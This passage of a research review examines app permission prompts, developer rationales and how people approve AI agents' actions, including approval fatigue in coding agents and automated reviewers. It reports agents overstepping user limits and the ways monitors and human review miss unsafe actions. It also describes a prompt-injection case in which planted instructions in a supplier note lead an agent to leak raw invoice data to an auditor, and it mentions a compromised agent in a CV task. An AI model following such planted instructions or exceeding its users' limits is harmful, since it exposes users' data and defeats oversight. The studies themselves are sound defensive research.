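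*Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels* (2025), a study of 190 people, gives a more favourable picture of store information. After reading an app's description, 51.6% of participants agreed that the app might collect, use and share sensitive information. Agreement rose to 70.0% after they looked at the permission list, 78.9% after the Data Safety Section and 84.7% after the privacy policy. Each source clearly affected participants' answers, but agreement is a weak measure of understanding, because a person who became more suspicious of all apps would also agree more often.

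### What each kind of study can show

Felt and colleagues asked both of their groups whether they had ever decided not to install an app because of its permissions. In the survey, 56.7% said yes. In person, where the researchers asked for details, 20% could give them. The survey question came after the quiz about permissions, which may have encouraged people to remember themselves as careful. Self-reports of caution therefore deserve less weight than observed behaviour, though observation also has limits.

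| Method | What it can show | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with a quiz | How people interpret a wording when asked to read it | Shen and colleagues: 6.1% fully correct | Whether they would read it unprompted |
| Observation | Whether people look | Felt and colleagues: 4 of 24 looked | How common this is in a larger population |
| Interview | How people describe their reasoning | Riyadh and colleagues: 18 of 19 tended to skip the safety section | Whether they behave as they describe |
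| Field log | What people decide on their own phones | Cao and colleagues: 16.7% of requests refused | What they thought they were deciding |
| Field log with a question at every prompt | How decisions vary with expectations | Mendes and colleagues: 92% of expected requests allowed, 38% of unexpected | How people decide when nobody asks what they expected |

None of these studies had an independent judgement of whether each request was justified, so they can't show whether users approve justified requests more often than unjustified ones, which is what an audit requires. Mendes and colleagues came closest by comparing Android's automatic grants with the person's own answers, but that tests whether the system follows the user's wishes, not whether the user has judged the app correctly. Even Cao and colleagues' large study had too little data on any single app to examine how people judged it.

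### Why a grant does not show understanding

Shen and colleagues directly tested how understanding relates to consent. They asked 1,200 people whether they would allow a request from each of three invented apps, then checked whether those people understood the permission. The table shows the share who allowed each request.

| App and permission | Android, understood | Android, misunderstood | iPhone, understood | iPhone, misunderstood |
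|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant finder, contacts | 51.3% | 47.1% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| Ride sharing, calendar | 58.4% | 66.0% | 56.2% | 66.4% |
| Utility bills, location | 73.7% | 82.7% | 74.3% | 79.8% |

In five of the six comparisons, people who misunderstood the permission were more likely to grant it, and in three of those the difference was statistically significant. The exception was the contacts permission on Android, where the comparison rests on very few people because only 6% of respondents understood the permission. Suppose that half of 100 Android users understand the calendar permission. At the rates in the table, about 29 of the 50 who understand it would grant it, and so would 33 of the 50 who don't. Slightly more than half of the 62 grants would then come from people who don't understand the permission, so it would be wrong to infer from the grants alone that most of these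 people understood it.

The choice of app mattered more than understanding did. People were most willing to share their location with an app for paying utility bills, although it is not obvious why such an app would need it.

In the study by Cao and colleagues, the most common reasons for granting a permission were wanting a feature that needed it (37% of grants), thinking the app would not work otherwise (25%) and trusting the developer (23%). All three can be sensible reasons, but a person can have any of them without knowing what the permission covers. The participants in Portugal had expected only 24% of requests for their call logs, yet they allowed 77%. A high approval rate for an agent company's requests likewise measures how much people want the feature or trust the company, and perhaps how little choice they feel they have.

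For *From Neglect to Resignation*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed the same smartphone users in China four times between 2014 and 2023, and lack of choice came up repeatedly. In the first interviews, most people treated permissions as a practical necessity. One had been reluctant to give a banking app a verification code but could not withdraw money without it. Many later came to see the same kinds of access as a way to track them and tried to limit it. By 2023, 20 of the 25 who completed the study had moved from acceptance through caution to resignation. One participant thought it reasonable in 2014 for the phone to access photos and audio, but by 2020 was switching off important permissions. In 2023 the same participant had more or less stopped trying, having concluded that companies would collect the data whatever people did.

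## Experiments on the reasons developers give

Experiments can show whether a developer's reason makes people more likely to grant a permission, because researchers randomly choose which requests include a reason. Cao and colleagues could not test this with the phone logs they collected. A reason that helps people audit should raise approval of justified requests and lower approval of unjustified ones, whereas one that only persuades them would raise approval of both.

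### Adding a reason to a request

In 2014, Tan and colleagues tested purpose strings, the reasons developers give in iPhone permission dialogs. *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) reports that 772 smartphone users responded online to requests for six resources, including location. People granted more requests when a reason was present, whatever it said, so the reasons seem to have persuaded them. However, Liu, Leng and colleagues point out in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Android Runtime-Permission Rationale Messages* that Tan and colleagues tested only one invented app, so the experiment may have missed a difference between good and bad reasons.

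Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, built clickable mock-ups of 30 real Android apps and made four versions of each. The app asked for permission either at launch or when the user reached the relevant feature, with or without a reason. Each of 473 participants in the United States used four apps, one in each version, and had a goal, such as holding a conference call with colleagues. The reason appeared in its own dialog before Android's permission dialog. It always began "This app requires access to your", followed by the resource, such as the camera or contacts, and the purposes. The researchers worked out those purposes by running each app and reading its code and description, so the reasons were specific and, as far as they could tell, true.

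People granted 74% of requests when apps asked at launch without a reason, and 92% when apps asked in context with a reason. The researchers estimated the two effects separately. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of granting (the number of people who say yes for each one who says no) by 2.73, and asking in context multiplied them by 1.48. Starting from 74%, a reason alone would raise the rate to about 89%, and asking in context alone would raise it to about 81%.

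People who saw a reason also said they better understood why the app needed the permission and felt better informed. When the app asked at launch, a reason raised their rating of how informed they felt by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale. When it asked in context, where the screen already gave them some idea of the purpose, the gain was about 0.29 points.

These participants may well have made better decisions, since a true reason gave them information. But the researchers had built each goal around a feature that needed a permission, so saying yes was usually sensible, and the experiment included no plainly unjustified requests. It therefore can't show whether the reasons helped participants decide well or only persuaded them to say yes.

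Participants also remembered the reasons poorly. When asked what a reason had said, they gave answers that were at least partly right 49% of the time and unrelated 45% of the time. The effect on granting was much the same among people who had remembered at least one reason. Of all participants, 37% thought that the operating system had written the reason, a mistake that Shen and colleagues also found among iPhone users.

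### Comparing 320 wordings

After finding that a reason matters, the same research group asked which words matter. Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel first coded 720 sentences from popular Android apps for *The Power of Words*, a paper presented in 2025. Of these sentences, 58% named a specific feature, 12% said something vague, such as that the app needed the permission to work, and 30% gave no purpose. Only 2% promised to limit what the app would do with the permission.

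The researchers then combined the parts they had found into 320 requests. Each request concerned the camera, location, microphone or storage. It gave a specific or vague purpose, and described either what the permission would enable or what the user would lose without it. It used one of five combinations of voice and politeness, from "You need to allow" to "We would like", and ended with one of three extra sentences or with none. Each of the 960 participants, who came from 31 countries, saw pictures of four requests and chose "Allow" or "Deny". Every request contained a reason, so the experiment compares wordings and doesn't test the effect of leaving the reason out.

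The table gives the main effects. An odds figure above 1 means that people granted more often, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Wording | Compared with | Odds of granting | Feeling informed (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific purpose | "to work correctly" | 1.12 | +0.16* |
| "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" | No extra sentence | 1.43* | +0.24* |
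| "You can change permissions from device settings anytime" | No extra sentence | 1.28* | +0.06 |
| "For more information, see the privacy policy on our website" | No extra sentence | 1.07 | +0.11* |
| "We would like" | "Permission is needed" | 0.71* | +0.06 |

For a typical participant who saw the plainest wording, such as "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly", these odds imply a grant rate of about 64%. Adding the privacy assurance would raise it to about 72%. Switching to "We would like" would lower it to about 56%. Elbitar and colleagues suspect that the polite phrase makes a permission sound optional, which it was, since participants were free to refuse.

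The assurance had the largest positive effect on granting, although participants could not check it. Because the researchers combined every part with every other, some requests asked for the microphone "to send voice messages to your contacts" and then promised that no personal data would leave the phone, even though a voice message has to leave the phone to reach anyone. The researchers tested whether the parts of a request changed one another's effects, but allowing for this did not improve their model. So there is no sign that people discounted the assurance when it clashed with the purpose, although the test did not single out those cases.

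The result for the privacy policy sentence is less certain. The experiment tested nine wording effects on each of four outcomes, so chance would produce about two significant results even if none of the effects were real. The policy sentence's result was barely significant (p = 0.047), while the assurance's effects on granting and on feeling informed both had p-values below 0.001.

Elbitar and colleagues advise developers to include an assurance only if the app keeps it, and they want app stores to check that it does. They acknowledge that a malicious developer could follow the same advice on wording to mislead people.

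### Google's experiment

Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, randomly assigned reasons for location requests to 2,579 Android users in the United States and found no effect on the users' decisions. Each participant imagined installing a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app, and saw a location request from each. The researchers chose these apps because a ride-sharing app works better with a precise location, a news app needs only an approximate one, and a wallpaper app needs neither.

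Some requests had no reason. Others had a fuller reason that the researchers called high quality, an uninformative one ("Your location is needed for app functionality"), or one that mentioned advertising. The table shows the share of people who allowed access to either a precise or an approximate location. The last column is the ride-sharing figure minus the wallpaper figure.

| Reason in the request | Ride sharing | Local news | Wallpaper | Difference |
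|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 84.5% | 59.1% | 38.8 points |
| High quality | 97.5% | 82.8% | 56.2% | 41.3 points |
| Uninformative | 97.3% | 80.5% | 56.1% | 41.2 points |
| Mentions advertising | 97.7% | 84.4% | 57.9% | 39.8 points |

Of the experiments on reasons, this one comes closest to a test of auditing, because the apps' needs give an independent standard for judging the answers. People approved the ride-sharing request far more often than the wallpaper request, and they distinguished the two just as well when the requests gave no reason. Among those who allowed access, 91% chose precise location for ride sharing and 29% for local news, which also fits what the apps do. Yet more than half of the participants gave their location to a wallpaper app, and telling them that the app would use it for advertising made no measurable difference.

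The sample was large enough to rule out a big increase. For the wallpaper app, the odds of granting with the high-quality reason were 0.74 to 1.09 times the odds without a reason (95% confidence interval), far below the 2.73 times that Elbitar and colleagues found in 2021.

However, the test of good reasons was weaker than the label "high quality" suggests. The wallpaper app's reason was that location would help "improve our service" and provide a better experience, which is about as vague as wording other researchers count as uninformative. An app that doesn't need location can't give a specific and honest reason for requesting it, apart from advertising.

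Few people seem to have taken in the reasons. After the last request, only 32% could correctly pick from a list the reason they had just seen, or say that there had been none. Berke and Johnson repeated the analysis for those 829 people and again found no effect. But this check covered only the ride-sharing app, which nearly everybody approved, so a reason could hardly have raised the approval rate.

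Smith and Jain (2027), in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, report an experiment with the same number of users and the same factors as Berke and Johnson's. Berke and Johnson thank Smith and Jain for helping to design the survey, so the two papers almost certainly describe one experiment and should count as one piece of evidence. Smith and Jain add that reasons could improve people's view of the platform if they did not mention using data for advertising. Android might therefore gain goodwill from reasons that did not change people's decisions.

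Smith and Jain also surveyed 323 Android developers about a rule that would require apps to give a reason for requesting location. Most supported it, and most expected it to be good for privacy and users' trust. Many also expected more users to grant access, but this did not happen in the experiment. In written comments, developers repeatedly worried that apps would give dishonest reasons and asked how the platform would verify them.

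### Why the results differ

The experiments' results conflict less than their headline findings suggest. The comparison of 320 wordings included a reason in every condition, and like Google's experiment, it found that giving a specific purpose had no significant effect on whether users granted permission. Google did not test a privacy assurance, which raised approval the most in the 320-wording comparison. The results do conflict on whether adding a reason raises approval at all. It did in the 2014 and 2021 experiments, but not in Google's.

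| Experiment | Participants | What people responded to | Effect of adding a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, 2014 | 772 | One invented app, six resources | More granting, whatever the reason said |
| Elbitar and colleagues, 2021 | 473 | 30 mock-up apps, six permissions | Odds of granting multiplied by 2.73 |
| Berke and Johnson, 2026 | 2,579 | Three generic apps, location only | None found |

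One likely cause is how much people already knew. Most smartphone users can guess why a ride-sharing app wants their location. The 30 apps in the 2021 experiment were more varied, and some wanted a permission for a feature users couldn't see, so people could learn more from a reason. Interviews by Riyadh and colleagues support this explanation, suggesting that people form expectations long before a prompt appears, as they decide what kind of app they need and look for one. But if reasons mattered only when people lacked context, they should have raised approval less when apps asked at the relevant moment, and in the 2021 data their effect on approval did not clearly depend on timing.

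Attention probably mattered too. In the 2021 experiment, the reason appeared in its own dialog. In Google's, it shared a dialog with two choices, one about precision and one about whether and for how long to allow access. The 2021 participants also did better on a harder memory test, since they had to recall the reason in their own words, while Google's participants only had to recognise it. Part of that advantage may have come from practice, because the 2021 participants answered the memory question after each of two apps and could expect it the second time.

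Every participant in the 2021 experiment saw some requests with reasons and some without, whereas Google's comparison group never saw a reason. Seeing both kinds of request made the reasons conspicuous and may have hinted at what the researchers were studying.

None of the experiments varied these features separately, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. Familiarity and attention seem to me the better explanations, because both fit the low recognition score and the strong effect of app type. If so, the 2021 result is also the better guide to agents. Few people have a clear idea of what a receipts plugin needs, so the reason its developer gives, true or not, could influence them more than a ride-sharing app's would.

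### Wording that steers people

A request can also add pressure without adding information, for example through loss or gain framing, which stresses what a person will lose by refusing or gain by accepting. *Analysing the Influence of Loss-Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour* (Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues, 2023) tested this framing on 848 people in the United Kingdom. Each person saw one request from an invented navigation app, Atlasly, for access to their location, storage or camera. The neutral version said only that Atlasly would like access. The loss version added that declining would "deteriorate your user experience with the app", and the gain version said that accepting would "enhance" it. Neither of these two versions explained what the app would do with the permission.

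The loss version made people more likely to accept, but only when they could not easily tell why the app was requesting the permission. In those cases, the gain version made them less likely to accept, possibly because it made them suspicious. Wording therefore influenced people when the permission's purpose was least clear to them, which is also when an audit would have been most useful.

In the comparison of 320 wordings, however, people granted requests that described a loss about as often as those that described a benefit. Half of the requests describing a loss named a particular feature that would stop working, which is more informative than a general threat to the user's experience. The purposes were also fairly easy to understand. For both reasons, the two experiments may not conflict.

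Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues (2025), in *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem*, matched the reasons web pages gave for permission requests with records of how Chrome users answered the browser's prompts. After adjusting for the type of permission and other features of the text, they found that a positive tone was associated with a grant rate 18 percentage points higher than on pages with no reason. The rate was 11 points higher with reassurance about data use, but only 4 points higher with an explanation of what the permission was for. It was 20 points lower with warnings about the consequences of refusing, though this figure comes from just five pages.

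These are associations, and sites that reassure visitors may also be better known or ask for permissions that visitors expect to give. The researchers collected the text in early 2023 and the decisions in August 2024, so some pages had probably changed in between. They call for a controlled experiment. Still, reassurance was more strongly associated with granting permission than explanation was, and the phone experiment found the same order.

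The website study also suggests why developers might leave out useful facts. When a page offered an alternative to the permission, such as typing an address instead of sharing a location, the grant rate was 9 points lower. A person deciding whether to share their location would want to know about that option, but a developer who wants a high grant rate has a reason not to mention it.

European regulators regard some of this wording as manipulation. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues quote the European Data Protection Board, which warns against "emotional steering", or using words or images to make people feel either safe and rewarded or anxious and guilty. They also describe confirmshaming, which is wording a button or message to make people feel guilty about refusing. An earlier study they cite found positive framing in 30% of 407 cookie banners and negative framing in 2%. The wording of a tool's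 description can similarly sway which tool a language-model agent picks.

### How accurate real reasons are

Researchers wrote most of the reasons in these experiments. To find out what developers write, Liu and colleagues examined 83,244 Android apps in 2018 and found reasons in the files of 23.8% of them. Depending on the type of permission, between 23% and 77% of the reasons gave no more information than Android's own prompt. Android's guidance encourages developers to give a reason when the purpose of a permission is unclear, but for most types of permission they gave reasons more often when the purpose was clear.

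Some reasons were wrong. Liu and colleagues compared the permission that each reason described with those the app had requested from the same permission group. Some FM radio apps said they only needed to know when a call came in, so that they could pause the music, but had also requested permission to make calls. Of the 2,070 apps that explained a phone permission, at least 176 (8.5%) described it incorrectly. The figure was at least 169 of 2,607 (6.5%) for contacts, but only 12 of 7,088 for location, probably because most developers wrote "location" without saying how precise it would be, so there was little to get wrong.

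These are minimum figures, because the comparison can catch a developer who names the wrong permission but not one who names the right one and lies about its use. Some errors also worked against the developer. In 37 of the 176 phone cases, the app had requested less than its reason described, which might lead people to refuse a harmless request.

To see how apps used the data, researchers have to run them. For *SCOPE*, researchers explored 600 popular apps from the Chinese market by hand and recorded which part of each app used the protected data. Of the 1,031 permission requests they triggered, 15% had no explanation. That is a much smaller share than in 2018, but the two studies covered different markets and counted different things. The researchers then assessed the 873 explanations they found:

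| Problem | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Too vague, such as "to provide better services" | 43 |
| Technical jargon | 9 |
| Manipulative, such as an unsupported claim that the user must agree | 18 |
| Left out a use of the data | 246 |

Most of the omissions involved third-party code, which developers add to their apps for purposes such as advertising and which shares all of an app's permissions. The developer of one navigation app said it used location to plan routes and find nearby vehicles, but an advertising component from ByteDance was also reading the location in the background. There were probably more omissions than the researchers found, because they could record only the uses that occurred during their tests.

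A careful reader could have noticed the problems in the 70 explanations in the first three rows. The 246 omissions were more than three times as common, and nobody could have found them by reading the explanations. The navigation app's explanation was specific, plausible and polite, so it would have followed most published advice on how to write a reason.

On the web, the reasons given for permission requests are often generic. Elbitar and colleagues found about 85,000 pages with a reason for a permission request, and roughly 83,000 of them used code from one of ten ready-made libraries. About 64,000 used the same library, OneSignal, with the message "We'd like to show you notifications for the latest news and updates." The researchers could not confirm that every page displayed its message. A visitor can learn from the OneSignal message what kind of permission a site wants, but not what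 that site will send or how often.

### Whether people who feel informed are informed

Several of these researchers also asked people how informed they felt. Both phone experiments by Elbitar's group used a scale from health psychology that measures how patients feel about choosing or refusing a treatment. People rate statements such as "I made a well-informed choice", so the scale measures their confidence and doesn't test what they know.

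Information does affect the ratings. True and specific reasons raised them in 2021, and specific purposes raised them in 2025. The framing sentences from Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues, which gave no information about the purpose, had no significant effect on how informed people felt.

But uninformative statements also raised the ratings. The unverified privacy assurance raised them by 0.24 points, compared with 0.16 for a specific purpose. Mentioning a privacy policy may also have raised them, although the mention included no details or link. Elbitar and colleagues call this finding "somewhat worrisome". They suggest that people may see such a sentence as a sign of openness, or may assume that Google or other users have already checked the policy. More charitably, they suggest that participants imagined they could read the policy if they wanted to.

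People's ratings of how well informed they felt were more strongly linked to their decision than to any wording. In the comparison of 320 wordings, people who granted a permission rated themselves 1.08 points better informed than people who refused, after adjusting for the wording and privacy concerns. In the 2021 experiment, the difference was 0.44. People gave these ratings after deciding, so they may have been justifying their choice. Feeling informed may also have made them willing to agree.

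Feeling informed and being informed seem to be related to granting in opposite ways. When Shen and colleagues tested what people knew about permissions, those who misunderstood a permission were usually more likely to grant it. The studies used different people and apps, so the comparison is indirect, but some of the people who feel best informed may understand the least.

None of the experiments on reasons checked this directly by having the same people rate their confidence and take a test of what the permission allowed. None attached the same assurance to both an app that complied with it and an app that violated it.

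## Experiments with people who approve agents' actions

Researchers can script an agent's actions in these experiments, so they know in advance which ones a person should refuse. In 2026, researchers used scripted agents to test whether people judge requests better when they see more information or decide in a different way.

### More information in the approval prompt

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from one supplier contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent has permission to send files, and the file name looks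 ordinary. The request also describes the action accurately. Sending the file is wrong only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four approval prompts. The short description included only the agent's proposed action. A second version added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient. The full log also included the user's original instructions and an ordered list of everything the agent had done. The consequence statement used the same facts as the full log but connected them. It quoted the user's restriction and, just above the buttons, stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Participants still had to work out for themselves that this broke the restriction.

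Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, for a total of 960. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. The difference column in the table shows how well people distinguished legitimate actions from unsafe ones.

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Difference | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 points | 16.3 seconds |
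| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 points | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 points | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 points | 33.2 seconds |

The short description is the closest of the four to an ordinary capability request. It helped people somewhat, since they approved far more of the legitimate actions than of the unsafe ones, but they still approved more than half of the unsafe ones.

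Most of the improvement came from extra information. The full log added both the user's restriction and the history of the agent's steps, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Telling people what the user had forbidden may account for much of the improvement.

The benefit of the consequence statement over the full log is less certain. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe actions with the statement and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for the type of task and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement reduced approvals of unsafe actions by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, which includes no effect. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the statement. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each prompt.

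Better information also has drawbacks. Compared with the short description, the consequence statement doubled the median decision time and raised participants' workload ratings from 27.3 to 43.0. Participants also refused seven more of the 120 legitimate actions. These drawbacks would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are much rarer. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, and people respond as they did in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the consequence statement would stop about three more unsafe actions, but also block about 58 more legitimate ones and add more than four and a half hours of decision time.

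The statement also has to be correct. It always was in the experiment, but in a real product a program would have to trace where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this and tested it on 120 violations. It detected 107, missed 7 and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other 6. They have not yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong. They did test the monitor without a person, by having it block every action it flagged or could not judge. In 120 attacks on each of two small language models, the number of forbidden actions carried out fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks with the monitor.

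Participants in this experiment only had to review requests. People who are busy with their own task notice much less. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, asked 303 people to do jobs such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. Fewer than one in ten noticed anything odd when they saw only a general warning at the start. About a fifth noticed when a reminder accompanied every answer, and about a quarter when an alert interrupted their work. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so these figures are rough, but most people missed the attack even with the strongest warning.

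### Rules written in advance

People could also decide what to allow before the agent starts, when no prompt is interrupting them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, getting the user to the airport and tidying up travel plans. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

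One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For another 44, a language model first reviewed the actions, allowed eight and left ten for the participant. The remaining 35 wrote their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Yan assigned the actions to categories by hand, so mistakes by the tool classifier Yan built could not affect the results.

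The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 39.6%, compared with 59.6% for people who decided case by case and 53.9% for those with automated review. After adjustment, the gap between rules and case-by-case approval was 20.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), or about 1.4 overreach actions per person. The gap between rules and automated review was 14.5 points, which was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

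Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision for later; 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

The "ask" rules explain why writing rules added little protection, but not why it protected people less than case-by-case approval did, since people who decided case by case also answered prompts. The gap arose because people who had written rules approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people who decided case by case. If the rule writers had also approved 40.3%, about 95 of the 245 overreach actions would have gone ahead, and their rules would have protected them slightly better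 than case-by-case approval did.

| Overreach action | Case by case | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
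| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

The table shows the share of prompts that people approved. Yan's data can't show why this share was higher among people who had written rules. Tiredness is an unlikely reason, because they saw fewer prompts than the case-by-case group (an average of 10.9, compared with 18). Perhaps having set rules made people feel protected, so they treated each prompt as a formality, but nobody has tested this.

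Not every approval was a mistake. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport, and a user may reasonably accept help they didn't ask for. But some approvals contradicted what people had said earlier. Before the simulation, Yan asked participants about similar actions, such as whether an assistant should read their private messages without being asked. The people who wrote rules later received 56 prompts for kinds of actions they had said should never happen, and they approved 24.

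The results for the group with automated review show a different weakness. The model correctly left all seven overreach actions for the participants to decide, along with three necessary ones, but the participants approved 46.1% of the overreach actions. Even a checker that catches every bad request gives limited protection if the person making the final decision approves nearly half of them.

Participants reported feeling in control with all three designs, and their ratings did not differ reliably, although the rules let through more overreach. Writing rules did not clearly save time. People spent an average of 129 seconds on decisions with rules, including setup, compared with 142 seconds case by case, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Any saving would probably grow over a longer period, since people only have to write the rules once.

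Narrower rules might encourage people to settle more decisions in advance. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system that lets a user permanently allow an action within certain limits, such as one project folder, and asks again if the agent goes beyond them. Sixteen people tried both this system and an ordinary prompt with an "Always Allow" button. They gave lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with the narrower options and 13.3% with the ordinary button. This supports Yan's suggestion that broad categories contributed to the number of "ask" rules. For example, a rule against deleting anything would also have stopped the assistant from clearing out junk mail. But broad categories can't fully explain the "ask" rules. In Yan's simulation, all the actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate action. People had no way of knowing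 this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

The same 16 people also wrote limits in their own words, such as only sending email to addresses at one company. The system turned 45 of their 48 sentences into working rules. The failures included "don't touch my photos", which was too vague for it to interpret. Ordinary language therefore worked fairly well for stating limits, provided that software enforced them. The researchers did not report whether people refused more of the harmful requests when they had the narrower options, so the experiment provides evidence about their willingness to set limits but not about their judgement.

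### Approval rates in deployed coding agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, reports 97%. The earlier post attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

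A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests may be harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The paper illustrates the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of those. If its decisions were about right, a person who read every request carefully would also have approved about 99%, so the approval rate would barely distinguish that person from someone who approved everything without reading it.

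Anthropic tested how carefully people approve commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains part of the drop, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached more prompts. Randomly assigning the number of prompts each tester sees would show how much of the drop is due to fatigue.

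Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most manual approval with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so it is unclear how well they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. The classifier also did worse on a small set of real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, missing 17% of 52. In its earlier post, Anthropic acknowledged that someone who reviews every action carefully might be worse off with the classifier. These limitations do not easily explain why the testers failed on 86% of commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, and sampling error accounts for only about two points either way.

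Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different tasks.

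Claude Code users are more critical when asked to approve a whole plan. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, although many of these rejections may only mean that the user wants a different approach. The coding agent Devin also asks users to approve a plan, and later to review the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Users may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions, but approving a plan doesn't settle which commands the agent will use to carry it out.

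Many people avoid prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands. For 43% of users, the rule covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code. A user who always allows Python has in effect approved anything the receipts plugin's script might contain, including in later versions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of Python rule among a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI, whose staff presumably know the risks better than most people.

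Similar habits appear in accident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show the user what the script does. Because people chose whether to report these problems, the reports show how approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

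Experience seems to make people more permissive. New users of Claude Code let it run a whole session without approval about 20% of the time, and the share rises as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed finished code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Some of this may be justified trust, since the agents' code may have improved over the same period and reviewers may have learned which kinds of change were safe.

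### How software practitioners say they decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use coding agents at work how they handle these requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee found careful reading exhausting. Another said that approving something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees attributed this to familiarity and deadlines, so Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what people want. A system that learned from such approvals would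 permanently allow actions that someone had approved only because they were tired.

About three quarters of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant other kinds of permission. This makes sense for a coding project under version control, because reading a file doesn't damage it, but it is a poor guide for a mail plugin, where the main risk is that the agent reads something private and passes it on. Respondents seemed to recognise this, since 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

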